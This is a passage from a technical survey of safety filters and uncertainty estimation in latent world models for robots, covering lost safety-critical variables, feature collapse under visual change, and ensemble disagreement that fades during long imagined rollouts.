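One can bound the defect without searching each fiber if the hidden variables contract, meaning that any two values of them move closer together over time. Suppose they start within a distance $V_0$ of zero, contract at rate $a$ and receive a push of at most $\kappa$ from the rest of the system. They then stay within $V_0 + \kappa/a$, and if safety changes by at most $L_V$ per unit along the fiber,

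$$\bar D \le 2L_V\Big(V_0 + \frac{\kappa}{a}\Big)$$

For the stable example, this gives $2 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.5/0.8)$, or about 1.4, more than three times the true defect.

Mootz and colleagues find almost exactly when certificates are possible for linear systems. A finite margin exists if safety doesn't depend on any growing direction that is never visible in the latents. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes bounded initial states and visible motion, and it doesn't cover hidden directions that neither grow nor decay. Someone who knows the system's matrices can check the condition before training a policy, but nobody has those matrices for a world model trained from pixels.

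### What model error misses on the cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues then trained small encoders that compress the four state variables of the cart and pole into two numbers. The plain encoders learned to predict the latent's motion and to imitate an expert controller. A second group was also trained so that a linear readout could recover the cart's position from the latent. They trained 30 encoders of each kind with matching random seeds.

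| | Plain encoders | Encoders with position readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average latent-model error $\gamma$ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable safety bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The bound is usable if the two margins add up to less than the highest possible score. Otherwise it doesn't guarantee safety anywhere. Safety here is 1 minus half the cart's distance from the middle in metres, so a defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 m of track and one of 0.032 to about 6 cm. With the plain encoders, a cart near the middle and a cart 1.5 m away could have almost the same latent.

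The latent-model error did not distinguish the two groups. Its ranges overlapped, and its average was somewhat larger for the encoders with the usable bound. A designer who chose between these encoders by how predictable their latents were might well have picked a worse one.

Most of the plain encoders worked in operation. The controller kept the cart on the track in 59 of the 60 cases, so the last row of the table shows what one can guarantee, not how often carts crash. The exception was a plain encoder that the table omits. In one of its runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent score was still 0.26.

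The count also depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, only 3 of the 30 readout encoders had a usable bound, because the model-error margin was four times as large as with $\alpha = 4$, the value in the table. None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any value of $\alpha$ tested. All these margins are estimates from sampled states, so they can help diagnose an encoder but can't certify it. The encoders also received the true physical state as input. Mootz and colleagues have not extended the theory to recurrent encoders with discrete latents, such as DreamerV3's.

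### Why training can drop an unstable variable

Ordinary training may not stop the encoder from leaving out the growing variable. Toso and colleagues prove that a loss of LeWM's type can reach its minimum when the latents contain no unstable direction. Their construction splits a linear system into an unstable part and a stable part that the unstable part doesn't affect. The encoder keeps only the stable part and rescales it to a standard Gaussian. The next latent is then perfectly predictable and the Gaussian penalty is as low as it can be, so adding the unstable part can't lower the loss. They also prove that a controller working from the latents can stabilize such a system only if the latents eventually reveal every direction that doesn't decay.

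The proof shows that such a minimum exists, but training may not find it, and the result was less extreme in experiments with a nonlinear simulated cart and pole. Toso and colleagues linearized the learned latent model around the upright position and computed a standard feedback controller from it. With the Gaussian penalty, this controller failed in all ten trials, but planners that searched over action sequences in the same latent models succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials. The encoder had therefore kept enough information to balance the pole, although the model was not accurate enough near the upright position for the feedback controller.

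One remedy is to have another network reconstruct the actions taken over several steps from the first and last latents alone. If two actions lead to different states, the latents must then differ. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, perfect reconstruction provably prevents the encoder from discarding any direction that the actions can reach in that number of steps. With this loss, the feedback controller succeeded in all ten trials. On a simulated two-legged robot, planning with the loss produced an average speed of 2.91 m/s, compared with 0.46 m/s or less with the Gaussian penalty and 3.61 m/s with the true simulator.

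The guarantee covers only what the robot's actions can change. It does not cover a fixed obstacle or the initial temperature of a pan, even when these matter for safety.

### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a real robot arm to test what happens when the camera doesn't show safety-critical information. They distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, the current observation doesn't reveal a safety-critical quantity, such as the temperature of wax in a pan. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it happens, but the robot can't anticipate it from earlier observations. For example, a camera can't show that an opaque bottle contains rice until the rice spills.

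In the wax experiment, the robot held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got too hot. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 remote-controlled runs, used 140 of them to train Dreamer-style world models, and labelled states as unsafe when the brightness of the wax in an infrared image exceeded 0.75. One model received only colour images, and another received both colour and infrared images. The researchers trained each filter entirely on imagined rollouts in its world model.

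The filter that used only colour images lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, a failure rate of 85%. The colour model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would itself lead to a failure, so the backup policy had learned not to lift. Late intervention was not the cause, since the filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit, though with a wide spread.

Ordinary accuracy scores barely showed this problem. After five steps of history, a classifier on the colour model's latent wrongly labeled 13% of situations as unsafe and almost none as safe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92, compared with 0.999 for the model with infrared. When the models predicted a further 16 steps without new images, the scores were 0.90 and 0.99. These differences are small compared with a failure rate of 85%, probably because the errors affected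 the one action that the filter needed.

In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot zone, but its colour image shows burn marks only after it has left. Inside the zone, a cool vehicle and an overheated one look the same in colour images, so they belong to the same fiber. The filter trained on colour images learned a policy of staying in the zone, where the vehicle overheated without visible marks. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

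### How much an image reveals about safety

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, which is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the label. They train a linear classifier on the encoder's output for a single observation and calibrate its probabilities. If $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the classifier's average log loss on test data, then

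$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ge \frac{H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}}{H(Y)}$$

A value of 1 means the observation determines the label, and 0 means the classifier found nothing useful. In the wax experiment, the value was 0.221 for colour images and 0.801 for infrared.

The information measure has an advantage over accuracy when failures are rare. If 10% of the states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is 90% accurate, but its estimated information is zero because it has learned nothing from the image. In the simulated hot zone, colour images gave an accuracy of 86% and an information measure of 0.18, while infrared images gave 98% and 0.91.

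The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the information is missing. The encoder may have stored it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The comparison also favors infrared, because the labels came from the infrared images. The measure covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the missing quantity will decay, grow or become visible later. In the theory of Mootz and colleagues, that determines whether there is a finite margin or no certificate at all.

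### Infrared images in training only

A robot may not have an infrared camera in everyday use, but its developers can use one in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues trained a third model whose encoder received only colour images while its decoder reconstructed both the colour and the infrared image. To make the infrared reconstruction possible, the latent has to include an estimate of temperature based on evidence in the colour history, such as how long the pan has been on the hot plate.

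The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, so its backup policy was sound. Its classifier also wrongly labeled only about 8% of situations as unsafe, compared with 13% for the colour model's classifier.

However, training with infrared did not make the temperature visible to the filter when it ran without infrared input. The filter with infrared input consistently intervened just before the limit, while the one with infrared only in training intervened earlier and at widely varying temperatures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the second filter can identify which actions make the situation safer, but not exactly when to act. In a kitchen, this might mean lifting many pans that could have stayed on the heat, which is a much smaller problem than failing to lift pans that are overheating.

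This remedy also depends on the developers knowing what is missing. Kim and colleagues chose infrared because they knew that temperature mattered.

### Caution as a substitute for information

In the rice experiment, a learned policy moved a bottle that might contain rice, and spilling the rice counted as a failure. Before each short sequence of actions, a DINO-WM-style world model predicted the outcome, and a classifier gave the probability of a spill at every predicted frame. If the probability reached a threshold at any frame, the robot held still. One version of the world model used only the camera, while the other also used touch sensors, whose readings can help tell a full bottle from an empty one.

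Kim and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal calibration. They took held-out action sequences that had caused a spill, checked the spill probability the model had predicted for each, and set the threshold low enough for the filter to miss at most 12% of them. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the camera model. The camera model had predicted a very low probability for some real spills, so its filter had to stop the robot whenever the predicted risk reached 2%.

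Calibration can limit how often a filter accepts a spill even when the latent contains little information, but only by making the robot refuse many safe actions. In an experiment with 50 trials, the robot poured the harmless empty bottle 18% of the time with the camera model and 60% of the time with touch. The reliability of the 12% limit depends on whether new situations resemble the calibration data.

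### How many refusals a latent forces

Some of these refusals may come from a poor classifier, and others would occur with any classifier because safe and unsafe situations look the same in the latent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure the latent's contribution. Their measure needs only recorded actions labeled by whether they turned out safe, whereas the fiber defect requires the true state.

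In a continuous latent space, no two recordings have exactly the same latent, so there are no shared fibers to count. They therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recordings whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Take 100 safe and 10 unsafe recordings in three cells:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

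A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe recordings must refuse cells B and C. Those cells contain 50 of the 100 safe recordings, so the overlap is 50%. The general proof uses the same counting argument. Any such filter must refuse every mixed cell, and the filter that refuses exactly those cells refuses the fewest safe recordings.

The overlap measure is sensitive to individual recordings, and a single unsafe one in cell B adds 40 percentage points. It also depends on cell size, so it is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution. It is not a limit on what a real filter can do, because a trained classifier can distinguish cases within a cell.

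The experiment used a simulated ball that rolls through a U-shaped maze. A block stood in a random place, visible in the camera images but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. The researchers compared filters on three latents. The planner latent came from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent came from the same kind of model with an added loss for predicting the labels, and the safety latent came from a separate encoder trained only for safety. They calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

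| Latent | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Safety latent | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The filter on the safety latent cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters also prevented most collisions, but often by stopping the ball permanently.

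To check whether the latents contained any information about the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner latent separated none of the pairs, and the distance between the two planner latents in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. The filter on the safety latent separated 86% of the pairs. All the encoders received the same images, so the camera did not cause the planner latent's failure.

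The planner's world model was trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues. Its failure to retain information about the block fits the limits of their theorem, because no action in this maze can move the block. Also training the world model on safety labels barely helped, although the researchers tried only one weight for the safety-label loss and trained each of the two world models once.

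All three filters in the table met the 2% target on average, but the one on the planner latent accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. This didn't show in the average because collisions with walls, which depend on the ball's position and speed, were common enough in the data to hide it.

Missing information can't explain all of the refusals. The same classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the full true state, including the block's position, but only 16.1% when given the safety latent. The safety latent can't contain more relevant information than the full state, so its information must be in a form that a small classifier can use more easily. The overlap also depends on how the encoder arranges its latents, because that affects whether two situations fall into one cell. A high overlap therefore shows that a latent is hard to build a filter on, but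 a test such as the paired scenes is needed to find out whether information is missing.

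## Unfamiliar images that receive familiar latents

An encoder can keep every detail that mattered in training and still give a new kind of image the latent of a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse. It breaks the second premise, that unfamiliar images receive unfamiliar latents, so disagreement can stay low no matter how wrong the prediction is.

### How feature collapse differs from lost information

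The difference lost in feature collapse is visible in the image, unlike the temperature of a pan, which a colour image doesn't show. The encoder could represent the difference, but training didn't encourage it to. For the robot that has pushed cups only on dry tables, water changes the pixels, but the training loss never covered a wet table, so it didn't favor any particular latent for one. The encoder might output a strange latent or the latent of a dry table. Training on recordings of cups on wet tables would encourage it to separate the two.

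*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes this failure in a model built like Dreamer 4. The model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places, but with the walls of a maze from the training data. Hansen and Wang trained the model on 200 simulated tasks and tested it on ten others. Reconstruction quality was about 38 decibels on the familiar tasks and 17.4 on the new ones. Fine-tuning on 50 recordings per task, made with random actions, raised quality on the new tasks to 35.8 decibels, a roughly 70-fold reduction in squared pixel error. The networks could therefore represent the new scenes once they had been trained on some of them. The low scores before fine-tuning don't by themselves show how often new images received familiar latents, because a decoder can also fail on an unfamiliar latent.

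### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

To rule out feature collapse, the encoder $e$ has to keep different images apart. Let $d$ be a distance between images. The two-sided Lipschitz condition requires, for all images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|e(x_1)-e(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. If a picture of a wet table is at least 10 away from every training image and $K_L$ is 0.2, its latent is at least 2 away from every training latent. The upper bound keeps tiny changes, such as slight camera noise, from moving the latent far, which would make the model generalize badly. Stretching every latent tenfold multiplies both constants by ten, so only their ratio is meaningful.

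A common way to encourage both bounds is to combine spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer computes $x + g(x)$ and $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.5$, the bounds for ten such layers are about 0.001 and 58, so they guarantee little in a deep network, even if the method works in practice.

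A continuous encoder that compresses 12,288 pixel values into a few hundred numbers cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible images. It can do so only for a restricted set of images, or for a distance that ignores most differences between pixels. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs, but someone still has to decide which differences are meaningful.

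### What image classifiers showed

Most of the evidence on feature collapse comes from image classifiers, whose features (the numbers just before the output layer) correspond to the latent. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They prove that if unfamiliar inputs may have any labels, the best worst-case strategy is to trust the model on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability elsewhere, which requires telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Their method, SNGP, combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output layer, which measures distance. In a small two-dimensional example, the network stayed overconfident far from the data with either change alone and became properly uncertain with both.

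Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, found that a simpler method, using a single network, detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble of five. They trained a residual network with spectral normalization, fitted one Gaussian per class to its features and treated low density as a sign of an unfamiliar image. They then measured how often an unfamiliar image scored as more uncertain than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. With training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the method scored 97.9% against pictures of house numbers and about 91% against two other sets of photographs, while disagreement among five networks scored 97.2% and about 91%. But when they fitted densities to the features of two older architectures without residual connections, pictures of clothing overlapped with the handwritten digits used for training.

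In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found that adding a reconstruction loss did not prevent collapse, even though a decoder can't redraw what the features have lost. In their toy examples, features that didn't help the classification could still disappear completely. The two-sided constraint did reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and it improved the detection of unfamiliar images on simple datasets but not significantly on harder ones.

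This could also happen in Dreamer, whose encoder also learns from reconstruction. Dreamer's loss covers only the training images, so it can't penalize a collapse that occurs only on other images. However, the size of the problem could differ, because reconstruction plays a much larger part in training Dreamer than in training these classifiers.

Later work found that earlier layers of the network often preserve the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar images. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that sees a mouse. Its last layer may place the mouse among the cats while a middle layer still separates them. The paper's method computes the share of total variance that lies within classes at every layer. Among the layers where this share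 is above 0.2, it chooses the one that separates the classes best and fits the uncertainty estimate there, without retraining the network. With this method, a network without residual connections performed as well as a residual network trained with spectral normalization. The middle layers of a world model's encoder could be monitored in the same way, but this would require a different rule for choosing a layer because the training images have no classes.

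*CLAPS* (2025) is the most direct test of what happens after a collapse. It keeps the features fixed and estimates uncertainty only about the last layer's weights. When unfamiliar inputs had unfamiliar features, the estimated uncertainty rose and the prediction intervals widened, as they should. When their features fell within the familiar range, the prediction error grew but the correction to the intervals stayed modest.

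### World models under new colours, lighting and camera positions

A change in an image's appearance can affect the latent in several ways, and disagreement can reveal only some of them:

| Latent of the changed image | Example | Prediction | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before, and the change is irrelevant | New wallpaper | As good as before | Low, correctly |
| Same as before, but the change matters | Wet table encoded as dry | Wrong | Low, wrongly |
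| Latent of a different familiar situation | Standing robot encoded as fallen | Wrong | Low, wrongly |
| Unlike any training latent | Strange latent under red light | Probably wrong | May rise |

Performance often falls sharply when images differ from those seen in training. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of change, including new colours, background videos, different lighting and shifted cameras. On six simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2's normalized score fell to about 0.32 under the harder changes of background colour or light colour, and to about 0.05 when videos replaced the background. DreamerV3's performance also dropped sharply under hard changes of background, light colour and camera position.

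Park and colleagues argue that the changed images produce out-of-distribution latents, whose errors then grow as the dynamics model predicts further ahead. If the latents were always out of distribution, disagreement might detect the problem. Park and colleagues support their argument with two-dimensional maps of the latents from a walking task, on which TD-MPC2's latents scatter when the background colour changes. The maps show that the latents moved, but not whether they left the familiar region or moved to a different part of it, because such maps distort distances. The cases in the third and fourth rows of the table would both look like scatter.

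Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested three models on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a block to a target. PLDM is a relative of LeWM with a more complicated loss. The table shows the percentage of successful plans:

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
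| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |

DINO-WM's success rate fell less, perhaps because its encoder was pretrained on varied images. But the rate was so low without any change that it could not fall far, and a new background colour still halved it.

In a separate experiment with progressively less familiar situations, prediction error in LeWM and PLDM rose with the shift. But the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so the size of the error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. In their earlier work on LeWM, Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour in the middle of a recording and measured surprise as the gap between the predicted latent and the encoded one. Surprise did not rise significantly on any of three tasks, including Push-T, but it rose sharply when an object suddenly moved to a random place. *Two Actions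 from One State* later found that LeWM reacted about equally to the colour change and the sudden move on the simplest of these tasks, so LeWM can be sensitive to colour. The experiments differ, but they suggest that a new colour can make a plan fail without causing much surprise.

Two other signals did respond. When Hansen and Wang decoded predicted latents and encoded them again, the mismatch, scaled by the amount of motion in the scene, averaged 3.9 on the ten new tasks before fine-tuning and 1.2 after fine-tuning on the random recordings. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an extra network to estimate the probability that the error in each part of a predicted video latent is below a chosen threshold. They report that this estimate detected unfamiliar conditions around a real robot arm, even when the predicted video was poor. However,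 they measure the error against latents that the same pretrained encoder computes from the real video, so the extra network's training target is wrong if the encoder misrepresents the scene.

None of these experiments measured latent disagreement under a change of appearance. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) trained a Dreamer agent with an ensemble of dynamics models, subtracted the ensemble's disagreement from the reward and built a benchmark that includes visual distractions. Their agent and benchmark could have been used for such a test, but they used disagreement as a training penalty and judged the agents by their returns, so the question remains open.

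*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) describes a suitable design. It renders the same simulated state with different lighting, backgrounds, sensor noise and camera positions, producing 1,200 changed images from 40 clean ones. It then measures how far the features move and estimates the region that familiar features occupy. Running an ensemble on the same pairs of clean and changed images would show which row of the table applies and whether the ensemble's disagreement changes.

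### Why predictors behind one encoder miss its mistakes

When the ensemble members share an encoder, two images with the same latent always get the same disagreement. If an unfamiliar image's latent is a distance $\delta$ from a familiar one, and no member stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, the standard deviation of the members' predictions can rise by at most $L\delta$. In the example of the five predictions, the variance was 0.004 and the standard deviation about 0.063. With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$, an image of a wet table could raise the standard deviation to at most 0.083, however the cup moves next.

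More members don't help, because the limit is the same for any number of them. To express doubt about the encoder, the method has to consider several possible encoders. Let $\phi$ stand for the encoder's weights, $k$ for the predictor and $y$ for a quantity that all models predict in the same units, such as the distance the cup slides. The variance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(y \mid \phi)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_k[y \mid \phi]\big)$$

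The total variance is the average variance among predictors that share an encoder plus the variance between encoders. Suppose three encoders each have their own predictors. Two encode the wet table as dry, and for each of them the predicted slide of the cup averages 10 cm. The third encodes the table differently, and its predictors give an average of 25 cm. If the variance behind each encoder is 1 cm², the total is 51 cm², of which 50 cm² comes from the differences between encoders. An ensemble whose predictors all share one of these encoders would give a variance of 1 cm².

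### Estimating uncertainty about the encoder

The most thorough option is to train several complete world models, each with its own encoder, but this multiplies the training compute. Hansen and Wang's model has 350 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and took 58 GPU-days to train, so five would take 290. Mei and colleagues consider ensembles generally intractable for video models with billions of parameters. One could avoid training the encoders by using several different frozen pretrained ones, but each would still need its own dynamics model.

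Latents from separate encoders aren't comparable, so the ensemble would have to compare predicted rewards or positions, which requires these quantities in the training data. Alternatively, one could fit a linear map from one latent space to the other on familiar images and check whether it still works on a new image. A large mismatch would indicate that the encoders treat the new image differently, but not which one is right.

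The closest evidence that separate encoders help comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, whose ensemble of five complete networks detected unfamiliar images well. Classifiers have an advantage here because class labels give all the networks a common output. The ensemble also did no better overall than a single network with well-regularized features. Networks trained separately can still make the same mistakes, and Liu and colleagues point out that an ensemble is overconfident far from the data if all its members are. For example, three encoders trained only on images of dry tables might all encode a wet table as dry.

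Another option, which takes less compute, is to treat the encoder's weights as uncertain within one model, for instance by leaving dropout on and encoding each image several times. This requires one training run and several passes per image. Because the sampled encoders share most of their weights, their latents should remain roughly comparable, but the encoders may also all give the same unfamiliar image a familiar latent. Becker and Neumann's model doesn't test this option, because its dropout is in the dynamics network. In the *CLAPS* experiment, uncertainty about the last layer couldn't make up for a collapse in the layers before it, which suggests why the location matters.

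The option that takes the least computation is a density or distance test on the encoder's features, like the density baselines for UNISafe, which needs one pass and no alignment. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) adds such a test to DINO-WM. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar data, to keep the planner from choosing actions that take the model's predictions outside the training distribution. This made the method more data-efficient in simulated robot tasks. The result supports using the test to guard against unfamiliar predictions, but recognizing that a new camera image has received a familiar latent is a different problem. If the features have collapsed, a density test on them fails for the same reason as disagreement.

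A pretrained encoder may make all these tests more useful. Charpentier and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved detection of unfamiliar images from 80% to 90% with one method and from 86% to 89% with another. In Hansen and Wang's comparison, the best of four pretrained encoder–decoder pairs reconstructed the new tasks as well as the familiar ones, both at about 36.5 decibels. Its pretraining data was probably varied enough that the new tasks weren't very unfamiliar to it.

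### When the encoder should ignore a change

Feature collapse can be desirable. An encoder that gives two scenes the same latent when only the wallpaper differs is working as intended, and forcing it to keep every visible difference can do harm. Charpentier and colleagues found that classifiers trained on grey digits did worse on coloured ones when the architecture preserved more of the input, possibly because the features then included colour.

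World models benefit from ignoring such changes too. VIGOR, the method of Park and colleagues, blends unrelated photographs into half of the training images. It trains the encoder to give the blended image nearly the same features as the original, and the dynamics model to make the same predictions from both. The table shows average returns under visual changes that the agents had not seen in training:

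| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six control tasks | 599 | 778 | 635 | 768 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | 40 | 132 | 64 | 98 |

Blending photographs into every training image worked much worse on the control tasks, so the model also needs to train on ordinary images. Camera rotations remained difficult. *Mask World Model* (2026) removes appearance more directly, using a bottleneck meant to keep a scene's meaning and drop its textures and colours. On four real-robot tasks, it succeeded in 56.3% of trials under new lighting and 42.5% with new object colours. It kept 62% of its normal success rate across all the changes, more than the methods it was compared with.

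These results show that ignoring appearance often improves control, but they don't make low disagreement trustworthy. The training procedure has to specify in advance which changes are irrelevant, and the same change can be harmless in one place and important in another. For example, a bright patch is usually just light on a wall but may be water on a table, and an encoder that has learned to ignore both will encode the wet table as dry.

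One could plan with such an encoder and run a separate density test on its earlier layers, which may retain more of the image's appearance. The test might detect the water, but it might also flag every new tablecloth. To learn which flags matter, the robot would need evidence about outcomes, such as how far a cup slides when the robot pushes it gently.

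## Disagreement during long imagined rollouts

Even if the encoder represents the first image correctly, an imagined rollout continues for many steps without a new image. The fourth premise is that disagreement still tracks the error at the end of such a rollout. This premise failed in the most direct test on RSSMs so far, where disagreement fell to normal levels while the predicted robot moved further from the real one.

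### Stopping rollouts of measured states

Methods that model measured states often use disagreement between ensemble members to decide how far to trust a rollout. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, justify this by assuming that the networks are large enough to represent the true dynamics. Their remaining errors then come mostly from missing data, which also makes the members disagree.

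A rollout can fail by entering an unfamiliar region or by accumulating small errors in familiar ones, so they set two limits. If $u_k$ is the uncertainty at step $k$, the rollout continues only while

$$u_t \le \kappa_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{t} u_k \le \kappa_2$$

With $\kappa_1 = 0.5$ and $\kappa_2 = 2$, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.1 at every step stops after 20 steps, although each step is well below the single-step limit. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop, a method that uses these limits. On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution, while two earlier methods stopped after 10 or 11 steps. Infoprop assumes that the ensemble has negligible bias inside the permitted region, so neither limit guards against an error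 that all the members share.

### How a rollout can become familiar and wrong

Suppose that a latent of 0 represents a robot standing up and a latent of 4 represents one lying on its back. In reality, the robot on its back stays there. The training data show mostly standing robots, and three ensemble members predict that the next latent will be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 times the current one. The rollout continues from their average. The table gives disagreement as a standard deviation:

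| Step | True latent | Predicted latent | Error | Disagreement at this step | Disagreement if each member continues from its own prediction | Running total of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

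Disagreement at each step falls while the error nearly doubles. The robot's latent is still 4, but the predictions start near 0. The low disagreement is correct only in the narrow sense that these predictions would be accurate for a robot whose latent is near 0.

If each member continues from its own prediction, disagreement lasts longer but still fades, because all three members move toward 0. In this example, the running total of disagreement grows in proportion to the error, because each step's disagreement is proportional to the error that step adds. If all three members used the factor 0.5, all the disagreement columns would be zero, but the error would be the same.

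*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* proves that the accumulated latent error stays bounded if the dynamics model contracts. The model in the example halves every distance, so if its one-step error is at most 2, its total error can't exceed 4. But lying down and standing up are only 4 apart, so a stable rollout can still predict one when the other is correct.

### Three kinds of rollout on four tasks

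In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether RSSMs behave like this. They trained Dreamer agents from images, using both Gaussian and categorical latents, with five runs per task of a million environment steps each. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and moving a cheetah-like robot, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Alongside each world model, they trained five small networks to predict the memory part of the next latent. They measured disagreement as the average divergence between pairs of predictions, a measure from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024).

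For every trained model, they collected 1,000 rollouts of each of three types, all 50 steps long:

- In a posterior-informed rollout, the encoder updates the latent with a real image before each one-step prediction.
- In a closed-loop prior rollout, no images arrive after the start. The policy chooses every action from the predicted latent, as it does when Dreamer trains in imagination.
- An open-loop prior rollout also has no images, but it replays the actions from a posterior-informed rollout. As the prediction drifts, the walker may take a step that suits a pose its predicted body is no longer in. This produces unusual combinations of latent and action.

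They chose the ten latents with the lowest disagreement along these rollouts as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. The familiar starts came from the first two types of rollout, and the unfamiliar starts came from the first and third. They then ran ten new posterior-informed rollouts and ten new closed-loop prior rollouts from every start. With five training runs, that gives 500 rollouts of each type for each task and kind of start.

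To measure error in physical terms, they trained an extra decoder that predicts the robot's physical state, apart from its horizontal position, from the latent. They ran each rollout's actions in the simulator and averaged the absolute differences between the predicted and true body positions. Adding this decoder hardly changed the agents' performance.

### Disagreement falls while the physical error grows

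Both kinds of latent gave similar results, so the Gaussian shape of the original RSSM's latent isn't the cause:

| Start | Physical error with images | Physical error without images | Disagreement without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows | Stays low |
| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then falls | Grows | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level |

Rollouts from familiar starting states matter as much as those from unfamiliar ones, because the predicted body moves steadily away from the real one while a monitor that tracks disagreement would detect nothing unusual at any step.

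Berger and colleagues attribute the fall in disagreement to rollouts being drawn toward latents that are common in the training data. To show this, they took the best training run for each task, projected its latents onto the two directions in which they vary most, and drew arrows for the average movement in each part of the plane. On all four tasks, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main streams of arrows.

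The attraction also affected predicted rewards. Across 5,000 closed-loop prior rollouts per task from random starts, predicted rewards were systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. Posterior-informed rollouts predicted rewards accurately. Berger and colleagues suggest that the common latents correspond to successful behaviour, since a trained agent spends much of its time doing well. A rollout drawn toward them would then predict success even where the robot has fallen.

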